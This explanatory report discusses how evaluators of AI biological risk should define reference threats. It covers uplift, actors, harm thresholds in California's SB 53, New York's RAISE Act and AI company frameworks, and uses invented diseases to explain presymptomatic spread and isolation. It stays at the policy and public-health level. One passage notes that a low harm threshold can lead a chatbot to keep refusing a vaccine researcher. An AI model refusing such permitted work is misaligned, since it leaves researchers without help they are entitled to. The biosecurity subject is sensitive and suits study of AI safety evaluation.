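# Criteria for Worst-Case Biological Threats in Assessing AI Uplift

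## Why biological risk tests need a reference threat

Many leading AI companies have committed to testing their models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help with biological weapons. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run their own tests. Each test produces a score, an expert's opinion or a comparison between two groups of people, none of which is enough to establish how dangerous a model is. To assess the danger, an evaluator also needs a reference threat. This is a description of a biological threat, covering its traits and the harm it would do, against which the evaluator judges how much an AI system helps.

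An evaluator might describe an invented disease, Tarn fever, as a respiratory infection that spreads between people before they feel ill, that no existing vaccine prevents, and that could kill a million people in a year. This description is specific enough to debate, even though it doesn't name a microbe or a method.

Epidemiologists would describe the threat in numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity and no control measures. If Tarn fever has an R0 of 3, one case leads to three more, and those three lead to nine. The presymptomatic share, θ (theta), is the fraction of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. If θ is 0.4, isolating every patient at the first symptom would still miss 40 of every 100 transmissions. Case fatality is the fraction of diagnosed patients who die. If 20 of 1,000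 diagnosed patients die, case fatality is 2%, even if another 1,000 people had mild cases that no doctor recorded. A countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or other medical means of preventing or treating a disease.

Evaluators also distinguish known threats, which are agents that exist or have existed, from novel threats, which somebody has newly designed or enhanced. Tarn fever as doctors first saw it would be a known threat, but a deliberately altered version would be novel.

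### The threat, the actor and the comparison

The question "Does this model help with bioweapons?" has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies the threat, who is using the model, and the baseline for comparison.

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." A chatbot gathers and explains what people have already written, while a biological design tool, another kind of AI system, predicts the shape of proteins or proposes new ones. A chatbot might matter a good deal for a known threat and much less for a novel one, so a single verdict on "AI" and "bioweapons" would combine two different findings.

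Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than without it, so it depends on what they can already do. A student who completes two steps of a harmless laboratory exercise alone and five with a chatbot gains three steps, while a professional who completes nine either way gains none. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting, but their lack of skill still limits them. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement in their capabilities could matter more in absolute terms.

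In a hypothetical example, a model raises a lone novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a well-funded expert team's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the team's by only a quarter, but the team gains 5 percentage points and the novice 0.09. If a thousand novices try for every team that does, the novices together add 0.9 expected successes and the team adds 0.05. Anyone who reports only one of these numbers is therefore choosing which actor to focus on, even if they don't state that choice.

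A test's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A new chatbot may look very helpful compared with a search engine but hardly helpful compared with last year's free chatbot, and both findings can be right. OpenAI's policy, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

A threat model states who might do harm, with what resources, by what kind of threat and on what scale. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting test results, gives an example in which the actor is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The standard requires developers to state the type of actor, the kind of agent and the AI abilities of concern for each test, because a score is almost impossible to interpret without this information.

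### The critique of the early studies

The people who first tested language models (AI systems that read and write text) for biological risk had no shared standard for measuring it. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this early work. The most recent evidence at the time came from two small studies in which participants played malicious actors and planned attacks. Participants with a leading model from mid-2023 did not plan better than those with a search engine by a statistically significant margin. In one of the studies, experts with the model scored higher on all five measures, but the differences could have been due to chance.

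Many readers found such results reassuring, and they were reassuring on the question the experimenters had asked. Pannu and colleagues doubted that this was the right question. An attack takes equipment, practical skill and time as well as a competent plan. No one had tested models trained on biological data, or several AI tools working together. Other researchers had meanwhile measured how well models answered biomedical questions, or tested their knowledge of sensitive research methods. Pannu and colleagues concluded that the studies tested for different risks and made different assumptions about which threats to guard against.

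The companies also lacked a common standard. Of the twelve developers in the authors' March 2024 survey, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a policy might restrict access once a model's laboratory advice matches a doctoral scientist's. One of Anthropic's triggers was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy on a set of weapons-related questions, compared with using Google alone. OpenAI described the threats a model might enable and the people it might enable to create them. If a model had met only one company's threshold, nobody could have told whether the two companies disagreed about the danger.

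Pannu and colleagues were especially critical of asking whether a model increases the risk of "bioweapons planning". They called the question ambiguous, too narrow (it leaves out accidents, for example) and difficult to extend beyond language models. They wanted evaluators to ask instead whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm to the public, regardless of intent. By such harm they chiefly meant pandemics in people and their equivalents in animals and plants. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, the later journal version by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, kept the finding about differing risks and assumptions. In a separate comment the same year, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) urged governments to say sooner which risks deserve most attention.

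Their replacement is better, but it specifies only the scale of harm and not the actor, and the authors concede that they find it hard to quantify how much acceleration counts. They also advise evaluators to test for abilities rather than specific pathogens or attack scenarios, since nobody can foresee how a future terrorist will misuse biology. That is a sound objection to a standard based on one scenario with one pathogen, but it applies much less to a threat described by its traits and harm, which is roughly what they propose themselves.

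The critique still applies two years later. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that companies' thresholds differ so much in scope and precision that outsiders struggle to compare them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory studies.

### Test sets and reference threats

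A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that an evaluator gives to a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a well-known example with 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how, written by doctoral-level virologists. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models score around 52% on it, while human experts score about 22%.

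That is a striking result about models, but the test doesn't measure how many people might die, how a disease would spread or which medicines would fail. Those are properties of a threat, and the test set contains no threats. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample report on a virology test whose questions include no pathogen that anyone has used as a weapon. The test can still be relevant to the threat if the evaluator explains why laboratory troubleshooting is a good stand-in for the ability that matters. A proxy task is a harmless task that an evaluator chooses because it needs skills similar to those a dangerous task needs. One example might be finding out why a culture of baker's yeast has died.

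A high score on a biology benchmark does not show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, points to a gap between biological knowledge on benchmarks and ability in a real laboratory. An uplift trial gives more direct evidence because it compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. For example, forty students might attempt the same harmless exercise, half of them with a chatbot. The result would still apply only to those students and that exercise. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the same problem, that companies' capability tests alone do not show how much the overall risk of an attack would rise.

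A reference threat may need several test sets, each of which may also serve other reference threats. An evaluator who treats a benchmark as the standard lets the people who wrote the questions decide, probably without meaning to, what the danger is.

### Worst, likely and representative cases

A reference threat can describe the worst plausible case, the most likely case or a representative one. Each suits a different decision, but people often switch between them without saying so.

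The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. This is not a prediction but the worst form the risk could plausibly take, once analysts have discounted extreme variations. For a pandemic, the UK government's scenario has half the population ill, 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 dead, or roughly 2.5 deaths for every hundred people who fall ill. The Cabinet Office explained in an earlier edition of its risk register that the scenario does not assume that changes in behaviour or government measures succeed in slowing transmission. Emergency planners can use the scenario to work out how many beds or doses they would need, and an AI developer can similarly use a worst-case scenario to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be.

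This kind of case is easy to misuse because it comes without a probability. UKHSA scores likelihood separately, on a five-point scale that runs from under 0.2% to over 25% within five years, so an evaluator who borrows only the scenario leaves likelihood out of the risk assessment. Deciding what is "plausible" also takes judgement. Older government guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), calls for a case that is "challenging yet plausible" and rests on appropriate background information, so that officials can compare one risk with another. Novel threats lack such information. UKHSA expects that a hypothetical "Disease X" would resemble one of its existing scenarios, but it did not consider its method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. Writing a worst plausible case for a newly designed agent goes beyond what UKHSA considered the method suitable for.

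The most likely case seems a sound basis for a laboratory's daily rules but is a poor guide to deliberate catastrophe. Pannu and colleagues note that traditional laboratory safety gives more attention to common mishaps than to rare disasters. Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so the most likely case in any given year is that none happens, and safeguards built for that case would not protect against an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 of 100 attacks kill ten people each and the hundredth kills a million. The most likely toll is ten, but the average is about 10,010, and nearly all of it comes from the one large attack.

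A representative case stands for a class of threats. Such cases are useful for setting common rules, comparing models and estimating total risk, though estimating total risk requires several of them. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues divide biological risk into scenarios by actor, target and type of agent. Representative cases can mislead if they are poorly chosen, and UKHSA admits that its own examples may not always capture the largest risk within a theme.

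The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* offers a useful parallel from nuclear security. A regulator can use a representative threat statement to write standard rules for a whole category of lower-consequence material. The operator of a particular high-consequence site can work from a "design basis threat", a description of the adversaries that its security system must be able to defeat. The parallel is loose, since these documents describe attackers and a biological reference threat mainly describes the harm. But one feature worth copying is that the state must plan, with the operator's help, for threats outside the design basis. AI policy has no settled equivalent, so if a company tests only against its own reference threat, there may be no one responsible for the threats beyond it.

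### The order of the choices

The best starting point for a reference threat is the harm floor, the smallest number of deaths or amount of damage that a given policy or law counts as catastrophic. According to Anterola and colleagues, California and New York set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion. UKHSA's top score for deaths starts at 5,001. The floor determines which traits matter. A poison that cannot pass from person to person may meet a floor of fifty deaths, but a floor of a million is hard to reach without spread. This is one reason some experts would put pandemics first and others object.

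The traits themselves come next, followed by the form of the definition, which can be a list of agents, a set of properties or a full scenario. A definition can be too detailed, and the older British guidance warns of risk descriptions so specific that officials cannot complete the assessment. The actor comes after that, since the actor's skills and money determine what would count as help.

Evaluators should choose tests only after defining the reference threat. They often start with the tests instead, because test sets already exist and a written test is cheap to run. They then end up defining the threat as whatever the questions cover. The risk estimate has to come after the tests because it combines their results with information that no model test can supply. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm of each success, then subtract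 the same product for a world without AI. They don't calculate a total for biology because they find the evidence too limited.

The last choice is what to publish about the reference threat. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as an accurate list of a bank's broken locks. Publishing a detailed reference threat can also create this kind of risk, and the IAEA advises states to protect comparable documents as sensitive. But outsiders cannot check a reference threat that is kept secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave hazardous details out of public reports, show them to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the report.

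## How much harm counts as worst case

A worst-case reference threat will usually far exceed the harm floor, but the floor still determines which threats an evaluator has to consider. Legislators and AI companies have chosen floors that differ by a factor of 40 or more, and several well-known definitions give no number.

### The floors in law and company policy

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or in more than $1 billion of lost or damaged property. This definition comes from the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

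The harm must arise from a single incident, and for biology the model must have given expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon. Five separate poisonings that killed 15 people each would therefore probably fall outside the definition, even though 75 people would die. An accident in a laboratory doing legitimate research would apparently fall outside it too. The law also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from sources other than an AI model, so its definition of the risk includes a rough uplift comparison.

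New York's legislators copied these two numbers and their conditions into the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

The 50-person threshold is a policy choice that changed during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people. By September 2025 the Assembly was considering a version that set it at more than 50. New York's original act used 100 or more, and legislators lowered this in March 2026 to match California's threshold, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 53 requires state officials to review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but it does not require them to review the casualty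 threshold.

New York's original act prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley notes that the same amendment removed this prohibition, and that the act now relies on disclosure and reporting, as California's does. A floor of 50 is much easier to defend for a duty to publish a risk assessment than for a ban on releasing a model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, sets no number of deaths for biological risk. It relies on the Act's broader idea of "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety or society that can spread at scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both the code and SB 53, applies this idea to models that significantly lower the barriers to biological attacks or accidents,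 or significantly increase their potential impact. The word "significantly" leaves much to the evaluator's judgment, though the company's general definition of systemic risk includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident.

OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher floor. By "severe harm" it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the phrase "severe harm", but with a figure of 50 fatalities, so anyone who quotes OpenAI on severe harm needs to say which document they mean.

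The number in the *Preparedness Framework* is fairly new and may not last. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* mentioned only severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still using the current framework to classify a model's hacking abilities in *Path to Astra*. But two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

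Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives no number for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic covers the legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

### Comparing the floors with real pandemics

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, approached the problem from public health. Its *Study by Center for Health Security identifies characteristics of microorganisms* (2018) defines a global catastrophic biological risk as an event in which biological agents could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. Its historical example is the 1918 influenza pandemic.

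The table below shows how many factors of ten separate each measure from California's floor of 50 people. In the table, OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000, the smallest number the word allows. Anthropic quotes the pandemic estimates from a 2023 paper by the economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, who took them from other researchers. The 1918 death toll is the paper's figure of 2% multiplied by a world population of about 1.8 billion.

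| Measure | People | Economic damage | Orders of magnitude above 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | 0 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | 0 |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Not defined |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 1.6 |
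| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, global catastrophic biological risk | No number | No number | Not defined |
| COVID-19 | 7–13 million excess deaths | $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024 | 5.1–5.4 |
| 1918 influenza | About 36 million deaths | 6% of GDP | About 5.9 |

Even the lower estimate for COVID-19 is 140,000 times California's floor and 3,500 times OpenAI's. The true gap is wider, because both floors include serious injuries, while the pandemic estimates include only deaths.

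The monetary thresholds are harder to compare. Much of the cost of COVID-19 was lost output, which fits OpenAI's "economic damage" but is not obviously damage to property under SB 53. This difference matters little for a pandemic, which would meet either casualty threshold, but it could determine whether an attack that closed a city for a month and killed ten people counts as worst case.

The Johns Hopkins definition is harder to apply, because whether an outbreak qualifies depends on the response as well as the disease. Tarn fever, the invented infection from the previous section, might be uncontrollable this year but manageable in ten years, after companies have developed a vaccine. People could reasonably disagree about whether COVID-19 qualifies, since vaccines arrived within about a year but millions died. The definition is useful for describing the top of the scale because it draws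 attention to missing countermeasures, but it would make a poor pass-fail threshold for a model, since nobody can know in advance that control will fail.

### The argument for putting pandemics first

The argument for prioritizing pandemic threats in testing starts from how contagious diseases spread. Suppose each Tarn fever patient infects three others, one patient in ten dies or becomes seriously ill, and nothing slows the spread. If the first patient counts as round one, there are 1,093 cases in total after round seven, with about 109 people dead or seriously ill, which passes California's floor. After round ten, there are 29,524 cases and about 2,950 people dead or seriously ill, which passes OpenAI's floor.

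So for this disease the fortyfold gap between the two floors amounts to three more rounds of infection. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so the calculation can't predict an actual toll. But the number of victims grows without further effort from an attacker, whereas harming 40 times as many people with a poison means exposing roughly 40 times as many.

Anthropic bases its priorities on this difference. Individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, and pathogens have caused some of the most damaging catastrophes in history. Anthropic concludes that the expected harm from a biological attack (its probability multiplied by its size) is substantial even if very few people try. It also sees little prospect of strong defences and thinks an attack might come without early warning.

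Anthropic's other reason is that an AI system might help attackers overcome a lack of knowledge and skill, which is one of the main obstacles to a biological attack. If it did, some of the harm would be attributable to the system. The company gives radiological and nuclear weapons less attention because getting the materials for them is a bigger obstacle than getting the knowledge.

Anthropic ranks chemical weapons lower because it believes an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic numbers, giving the authorities chances to detect the campaign first. This seems right for a toll in the millions, but it depends on setting a high threshold for harm. A single chemical attack could seriously injure more than 50 people, and California's legislators listed chemical and biological weapons together. Anthropic presents the ranking as its current assessment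 and intends to keep examining chemical threats.

OpenAI ranks these threats similarly. It builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, but prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe.

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), submitted to the US government's AI Safety Institute, recommends testing biological models first for abilities that could enable harm on the scale of a pandemic, because developers and evaluators do not have the resources to test for every ability that might lead to an accident or an attack. It cites Pannu and colleagues for this recommendation, so it is not independent support for their argument. The recommendation is only about what to test first, and does not justify never testing for anything else.

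### The case for likelier, smaller attacks

No terrorist is known to have started a pandemic. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties. The 2001 letter attacks in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others, too few casualties to meet even California's minimum. An evaluator who tests only for pandemics may miss the risk of another attack like the one in 2001.

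Some attackers also have reason to prefer smaller attacks. Someone with a particular enemy may not want to release a disease that could spread to and kill their own family and supporters. That risk would do little to deter a person who wants to kill as many people as possible, and it has no effect on accidents, but it may well reduce the number of attempts.

The most authoritative evidence for this side is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in 2025 by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee mainly studied what biological design tools could already do. It found that they could help design simple molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a working new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data was scarce. A toxin does not reproduce, so it harms only the people exposed to it. On this view, the tools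 could feasibly add only local harm. The committee also stressed that someone would still have to turn a digital design into a physical product.

The simplest reply is that a pandemic with the lower COVID-19 toll of 7 million would kill as many people as 140,000 attacks that kill 50 each. Attacks of that size would have to be more than 140,000 times as likely as such a pandemic to account for more of the expected deaths. Even someone who thinks a deliberate pandemic is extremely unlikely may hesitate to claim that ratio.

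This reply makes a strong case about which threat is more serious, but it doesn't establish which one AI makes worse. If a model doubles the chance of a local attack and doesn't change the chance of a pandemic, the size of the pandemic is irrelevant to that model. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems help at all with the larger threat, and the National Academies committee was sceptical about one version of the claim that they do.

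Its finding is narrower than people sometimes assume, however. A chatbot might help someone with a known threat by explaining and troubleshooting, without anyone having to design a new virus. The evidence on this kind of help is unsettled. Anthropic could not rule out that its stronger models give significant help with known threats, and it admits that it is hard to tell from good test scores how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. It also notes that experts disagree about how much practical skill matters.

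Supporters of the pandemic-first view can also point out that the committee described the tools available at the time. Companies need time to build safeguards, so a company that tests only for harms that are already feasible will start too late.

Later evidence suggests that the limit the committee described may not last, but it does not show that AI tools now make it possible to create new human pandemics. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the resulting viruses worked. The committee had considered designing a working virus beyond the ability of such tools. These viruses do not infect people, though, and the result does not show that a tool could design ones that do. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its most capable model at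 the time could not yet give experts or novices meaningful help with novel weapons, and described the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

### Floors that are too low or too high

If the floor for harm is too low, almost every capable model counts as dangerous, and the evaluation can't distinguish between them. Badly stored food at a large wedding can put 50 people in hospital, and any chatbot that can answer basic microbiology questions can provide information relevant to how that happens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made a related complaint that the US institute's definition of chemical and biological AI models covered many models that could not enable large-scale harm.

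Safeguards built on such a verdict also have drawbacks. Anthropic warns that blocking every use of its models that might bear on novel weapons could slow beneficial research in the life sciences. A low harm threshold can lead a chatbot to keep refusing a vaccine researcher's questions. SB 53 avoids much of this problem because it requires expert-level help and excludes publicly available information, so it covers fewer models than its low harm threshold would alone.

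A floor that is too high excludes serious attacks. An attack that killed 900 people would be a national disaster in any country, but it would fall below OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" unless enough people were also gravely injured or the economic damage was enormous. A floor at the level of COVID-19 would exclude even an attack that killed a million people. An evaluator could then find that a model gives real help with such an attack and still report that the model poses no catastrophic risk.

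It is also harder to show that a model has reached a high floor. For a local attack, the evaluator needs evidence that the model would help someone carry it out. For a pandemic, the evaluator also needs reasons to think the disease would spread widely and that public-health measures would fail to stop it. Each extra step adds doubt, and a company that wants to release its model has a commercial reason to resolve that doubt in its own favour.

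OpenAI answers part of this objection by saying that its safeguards address many harms below its threshold. That is a fair point about how it protects its products, but outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold more easily than to a general assurance, and OpenAI's published threshold starts at harm to thousands of people.

A single harm threshold probably can't work for both basic safeguards and the strictest measures. SB 53 allows developers to use thresholds with several tiers, and OpenAI already uses two floors across its two documents. A low floor makes sense for reporting and basic safeguards, where a false alarm has relatively minor consequences and poisons and local attacks should still be covered. A much higher floor makes sense for the strictest measures, such as withholding a model, because a false alarm there has serious consequences.

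Whoever sets these floors should also specify whether injuries count, whether the harm must come from one incident, and which losses count as damage, since these details can matter as much as the number. An attack that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would meet the floor in SB 53 but fall well short of the 50 deaths in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53.

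## Spread before symptoms, missing tests and missing treatments

After choosing a harm floor, an evaluator has to say what kind of disease could reach it. Public health researchers study the traits that matter most in order to stop natural outbreaks. Spread before symptoms, a missing test and a missing treatment each give a disease time to spread before anyone can act against it, so an evaluator can describe all three partly as delays.

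### The Johns Hopkins study of pandemic pathogens

The previous section discussed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's definition of a global catastrophic biological risk. That definition is part of a longer study, *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (2018), in which Adalja, Watson and colleagues asked which traits a naturally occurring microbe would need to cause a disaster on that scale. They searched the medical literature on every class of microbe and interviewed more than 120 experts from universities, industry and government. In November 2017 they discussed a preliminary analysis with many of these experts at a meeting in Baltimore.

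The conclusions are best read as the team's informed judgement, and the experts it consulted may not share all of them. The team did not score past outbreaks on each trait to see which traits predicted the outcome. It would have had little data for this, since its closest modern example, the 1918 influenza pandemic, is a single case.

According to the study, a microbe capable of global catastrophe would probably spread efficiently from person to person, mainly through the air, and kill an appreciable share of its patients. Few people would be immune, and doctors would have no effective countermeasure or not enough of one. The danger would be greater if people could spread the microbe during the incubation period (the time between infection and the first symptoms) or while only mildly ill.

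Much of the reasoning is about how easily people can stop each kind of spread. Gloves and gowns can stop an infection that passes through blood, and even modest sanitation can end an outbreak that spreads through dirty water. An infection that spreads when people breathe is much harder to stop.

Some of these traits are not properties of the microbe. Immunity depends on which infections and vaccines people have already had, and the lack of a countermeasure depends on the state of medicine at the time. Some of the experts thought that human error and poor preparation would matter more than any property of a microbe. One of the study's examples is a 2017 hurricane in Puerto Rico that shut down factories making intravenous fluids, which left hospitals elsewhere short of them. A reference threat that describes only the microbe would leave out immunity, available countermeasures, human error and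 preparedness.

The study also describes respiratory viruses as the most likely source of a global catastrophe, but cautions governments against dismissing other classes of microbe. For the same reason, an evaluator should treat the study's traits as a guide to where the danger probably lies, since a threat that lacks one of them may still be dangerous.

### How spread before symptoms defeats isolation

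Health officials can only isolate the patients they know about. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* says that measures aimed at known cases use resources efficiently but often don't achieve enough, while measures aimed at the whole population will probably contain an epidemic but at a high cost. Infectious people without symptoms are a large part of the problem. Someone in bed with a fever meets few people, but the day before they may have gone to work, taken a bus and visited a relative.

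Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out how much spread before symptoms matters for controlling an outbreak. R0 is the area under a curve showing how infectious a typical patient is on each day after infection. The presymptomatic share, θ, is the fraction of that area that comes before symptoms or without them.

Isolation can only reduce the rest. If it prevents a fraction e of the transmission after symptoms, the average number of people each case infects becomes:

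R = R0 × (1 − e × (1 − θ))

An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. The table applies the formula to two invented diseases, Marl fever and Sedge fever. They have the same R0, and for both, isolation prevents 80% of the transmission that would occur after symptoms start, so e is 0.8.

| | Marl fever | Sedge fever |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 3 | 3 |
| Presymptomatic share, θ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
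| People each case infects before symptoms | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| People each case infects after symptoms, without isolation | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| People each case infects after symptoms, with isolation | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| R with isolation | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| New infections in the fifth round, starting from 100 cases | About 42 | About 1,890 |

The health service carries out the same measures equally well in both outbreaks, yet Marl fever dies out and Sedge fever keeps growing. Even if every Sedge fever patient were perfectly isolated at the first symptom, the outbreak would still grow, because each would already have infected an average of 1.5 people.

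Fraser and colleagues state that perfect, immediate isolation can control an outbreak on its own only if θ is less than 1 divided by R0, meaning that the average patient infects fewer than one person before falling ill. For an R0 of 3, θ must be below a third. If isolation prevents only 80% of later transmission, the limit falls to a sixth. Tarn fever, the disease from the first section, has an R0 of 3 and a θ of 0.4, which exceeds both limits.

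The formula also shows why R0 is a poor measure of danger by itself. With the same 80% isolation, a disease with an R0 of only 2 and a θ of 0.5 would have an R of 1.2, so it would keep spreading where the more contagious Marl fever would not. An evaluator who specifies only how contagious a reference threat is leaves out θ, which may matter just as much.

Contact tracing can help when isolation isn't enough. Health workers find the people a patient has met and quarantine them, ideally before they become infectious. In Fraser and colleagues' model, tracing could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided that isolation was more than 90% effective. Tracing added little when θ was very low, because isolation alone was enough, or when θ was very high, because hardly any cases were detected in time.

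These results are close to a best case because they assume that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else and that isolation happens without delay. The paper reports that its equations overestimated the benefit of tracing when isolation was imperfect, so it uses a simulation of individual patients for those results. Neither method includes the large differences between patients that occur in real outbreaks, where a few people may cause most of the infections.

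Later work on COVID-19 suggests how much the idealised conditions matter. One study covered by the review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found that, with an R0 above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped transmission when less than 1% of it happened before symptoms, a far stricter requirement than 1 divided by R0. But the modellers accounted for the delay between symptoms and isolation and judged success over about three months, whereas Fraser and colleagues asked only whether an outbreak would eventually shrink.

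### SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread internationally in early 2003, killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. They had no vaccine and relied mainly on isolation and quarantine. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, has killed millions and is still circulating.

The timing of infectiousness explains much of the difference. Virus levels in SARS patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals had several days to isolate them before they became most infectious. When Fraser and colleagues wrote, investigators had not confirmed any transmission from a person without symptoms. Even with assumptions chosen to make θ as large as possible, Fraser and colleagues put it below 11%.

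Control still depended on how effective isolation was. Fraser and colleagues estimated that R0 for the Hong Kong outbreak was between 2 and 4. At an R0 of 4 and a θ of 0.11, isolation that prevents 80% of transmission after symptoms begin leaves R at about 1.15, and the outbreak grows. At 90% effectiveness, R falls to about 0.8. They therefore credit both the biology of the virus and the quality of the response.

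Estimates for COVID-19 are much higher but also vary widely. *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset for non-pharmaceutical intervention and containment* cites estimates from 18% to more than 50% for the share of transmission from people without symptoms. It also cites an early model in which presymptomatic transmission alone produced a reproduction number of 0.9. On that estimate, cases would have fallen only slowly even if everyone with symptoms had been perfectly isolated, and that doesn't count transmission by people who never felt ill.

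The range is wide enough to determine whether isolation can contain an outbreak. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and isolation prevents 80% of transmission after symptoms begin. The outbreak shrinks if θ is 18%, because R is 0.86, but grows if θ is 50%, because R is 1.5. Researchers disagreed this much about one of the most closely studied diseases in history, so a reference threat should give θ as a range and show the outcome at both ends.

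Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The modelling study *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* put presymptomatic transmission at 48%, with a range of 38% to 53%, but separately counted people who never develop symptoms. It assumed that they made up 45% of infected people and were half as infectious as the others. If the 48% is a share only of transmission by people who later fall ill, presymptomatic and asymptomatic transmission together account for roughly 63% of person-to-person transmission, and using 48% in the formula would understate θ.

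The share also changes during an outbreak. In the Marl fever example, 10% of transmission happens before symptoms if nobody intervenes. Once isolation removes most of the later transmission, the share rises to 36%, although the disease is the same and the outbreak is shrinking. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found signs of this shift early in the pandemic, as hospitals isolated patients more effectively. A reference threat should therefore give the value of θ before any control measures.

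"Control" also needs a definition. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, updates the 2004 work in light of COVID-19. It still treats R0 and θ as a "useful rule of thumb", but shows that officials who call an outbreak controlled may mean that no transmission remains in an area, that R is below 1, or that severe cases stay at a level hospitals can manage. COVID-19 plainly fails the first standard, but might now meet the third in countries where vaccination has made severe illness much rarer. An evaluator who describes a reference threat as "beyond control" should say which meaning applies and in what kind of country, since an outbreak that a rich health system can contain may overwhelm a poor one.

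### Missing tests and the cost of delay

For controlling an outbreak, it is more useful to know how many days pass before a patient gets a reliable test result and acts on it than to know whether a test exists.

Suppose Marl fever looks like an ordinary cold, so patients go into isolation only after a laboratory confirms the diagnosis. They carry on as normal during the two-day wait for the result, and a third of the transmission that would follow symptoms happens in that time. That is 0.9 infections per case, on top of the 0.3 before symptoms. Isolation now comes too late for 1.2 of the 3 infections, so the effective value of θ is 0.4. R rises from 0.84 to 1.56, which means that isolation no longer controls Marl fever and the disease spreads like Tarn fever.

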